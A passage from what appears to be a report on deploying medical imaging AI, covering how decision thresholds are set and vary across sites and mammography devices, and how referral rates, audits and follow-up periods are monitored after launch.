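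Small local samples make such thresholds unstable. The thyroid study set its thresholds five times, using 400 images from the same dataset each time. The probability below which the system advised against biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, and the share of test images sent to radiologists ranged from 23% to 39%. In their external test, Shafie and colleagues reset the threshold on 20% of the Canadian cases, which would include about 30 cancers. Even a threshold that catches all 30 could have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

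A hospital that uses several machines may need more than one threshold. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The system gives each examination a cancer score from 0 to 100. Setting a threshold on this score raises the same problem as setting one on an uncertainty score.

| Device | Flagged at a common threshold of 23 | Sensitivity | Own threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity |
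|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Separate thresholds reduced the overall share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more of the cancers that radiologists had found. Sensitivity on the Philips device remained poor, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for the system. The true benefit may be smaller, because they chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same mammograms.

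Kelly and colleagues reset the system's thresholds after about two weeks of live use at the two London services. They had no cancer outcomes yet, so they used the recall rate instead, aiming for the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader. With the new thresholds, the system recalled 6.7% of women at one service and 10.0% at the other, while human readers recalled 4.7% at both. At the second service, the system exceeded the limit by more than three points, even though the threshold was based on that service's own recent data.

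### What to monitor after launch

The referral rate is the quickest signal because it needs no labels. With 500 cases a week and a true rate of 20%, chance alone will make the weekly rate vary between about 16% and 24%. The London data varied substantially from week to week, so a hospital should expect false alarms and also look at longer periods. It should also track the rate for each device, since a change on one scanner may not show in the overall rate.

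A change in the referral rate does not always mean the threshold has failed. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, using the same threshold at three sites spared 55.0%, 58.9% and 39.0% of biopsy cases from extra staining. The share of benign cases at those sites was 55%, 59% and 40%, so the difference came almost entirely from the mix of patients. The threshold missed 6.5% to 10.1% of cancers, depending on the site.

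Silent failures can also rise while the referral rate stays stable, and only an audit of retained cases will find them. A random 5% audit of 10,000 retained cases a year covers about 125 per quarter. Doctors would find two or three errors per quarter at a 2% error rate and about five at 4%. Even if the rate were still 2%, they would find five or more errors in about one quarter out of nine. The two rates are much easier to tell apart over a full year, when the expected numbers are 10 and 20. To avoid waiting that long after a change of scanner or software, the hospital should temporarily audit more cases.

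Maganti also recommends tracking the error AUROC on a small labelled subset and changing the referral method if it falls below about 0.70. At the patient level, a subset with ten errors is too small to distinguish an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.70.

Some labels take years to obtain. British women attend breast screening every three years, and a missed cancer may be found only between visits or at the next one. Referred patients are diagnosed much sooner, so early figures cover mainly the cases that doctors have already checked. Each error rate therefore needs a stated follow-up period, and comparisons over time should use the same one. In Kelly and colleagues' retrospective study, the system's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening and 54.1% when they counted all cancers found within 39 months. They recalculated the older results with three months of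 follow-up, the period available for the new London patients, before comparing the two groups.
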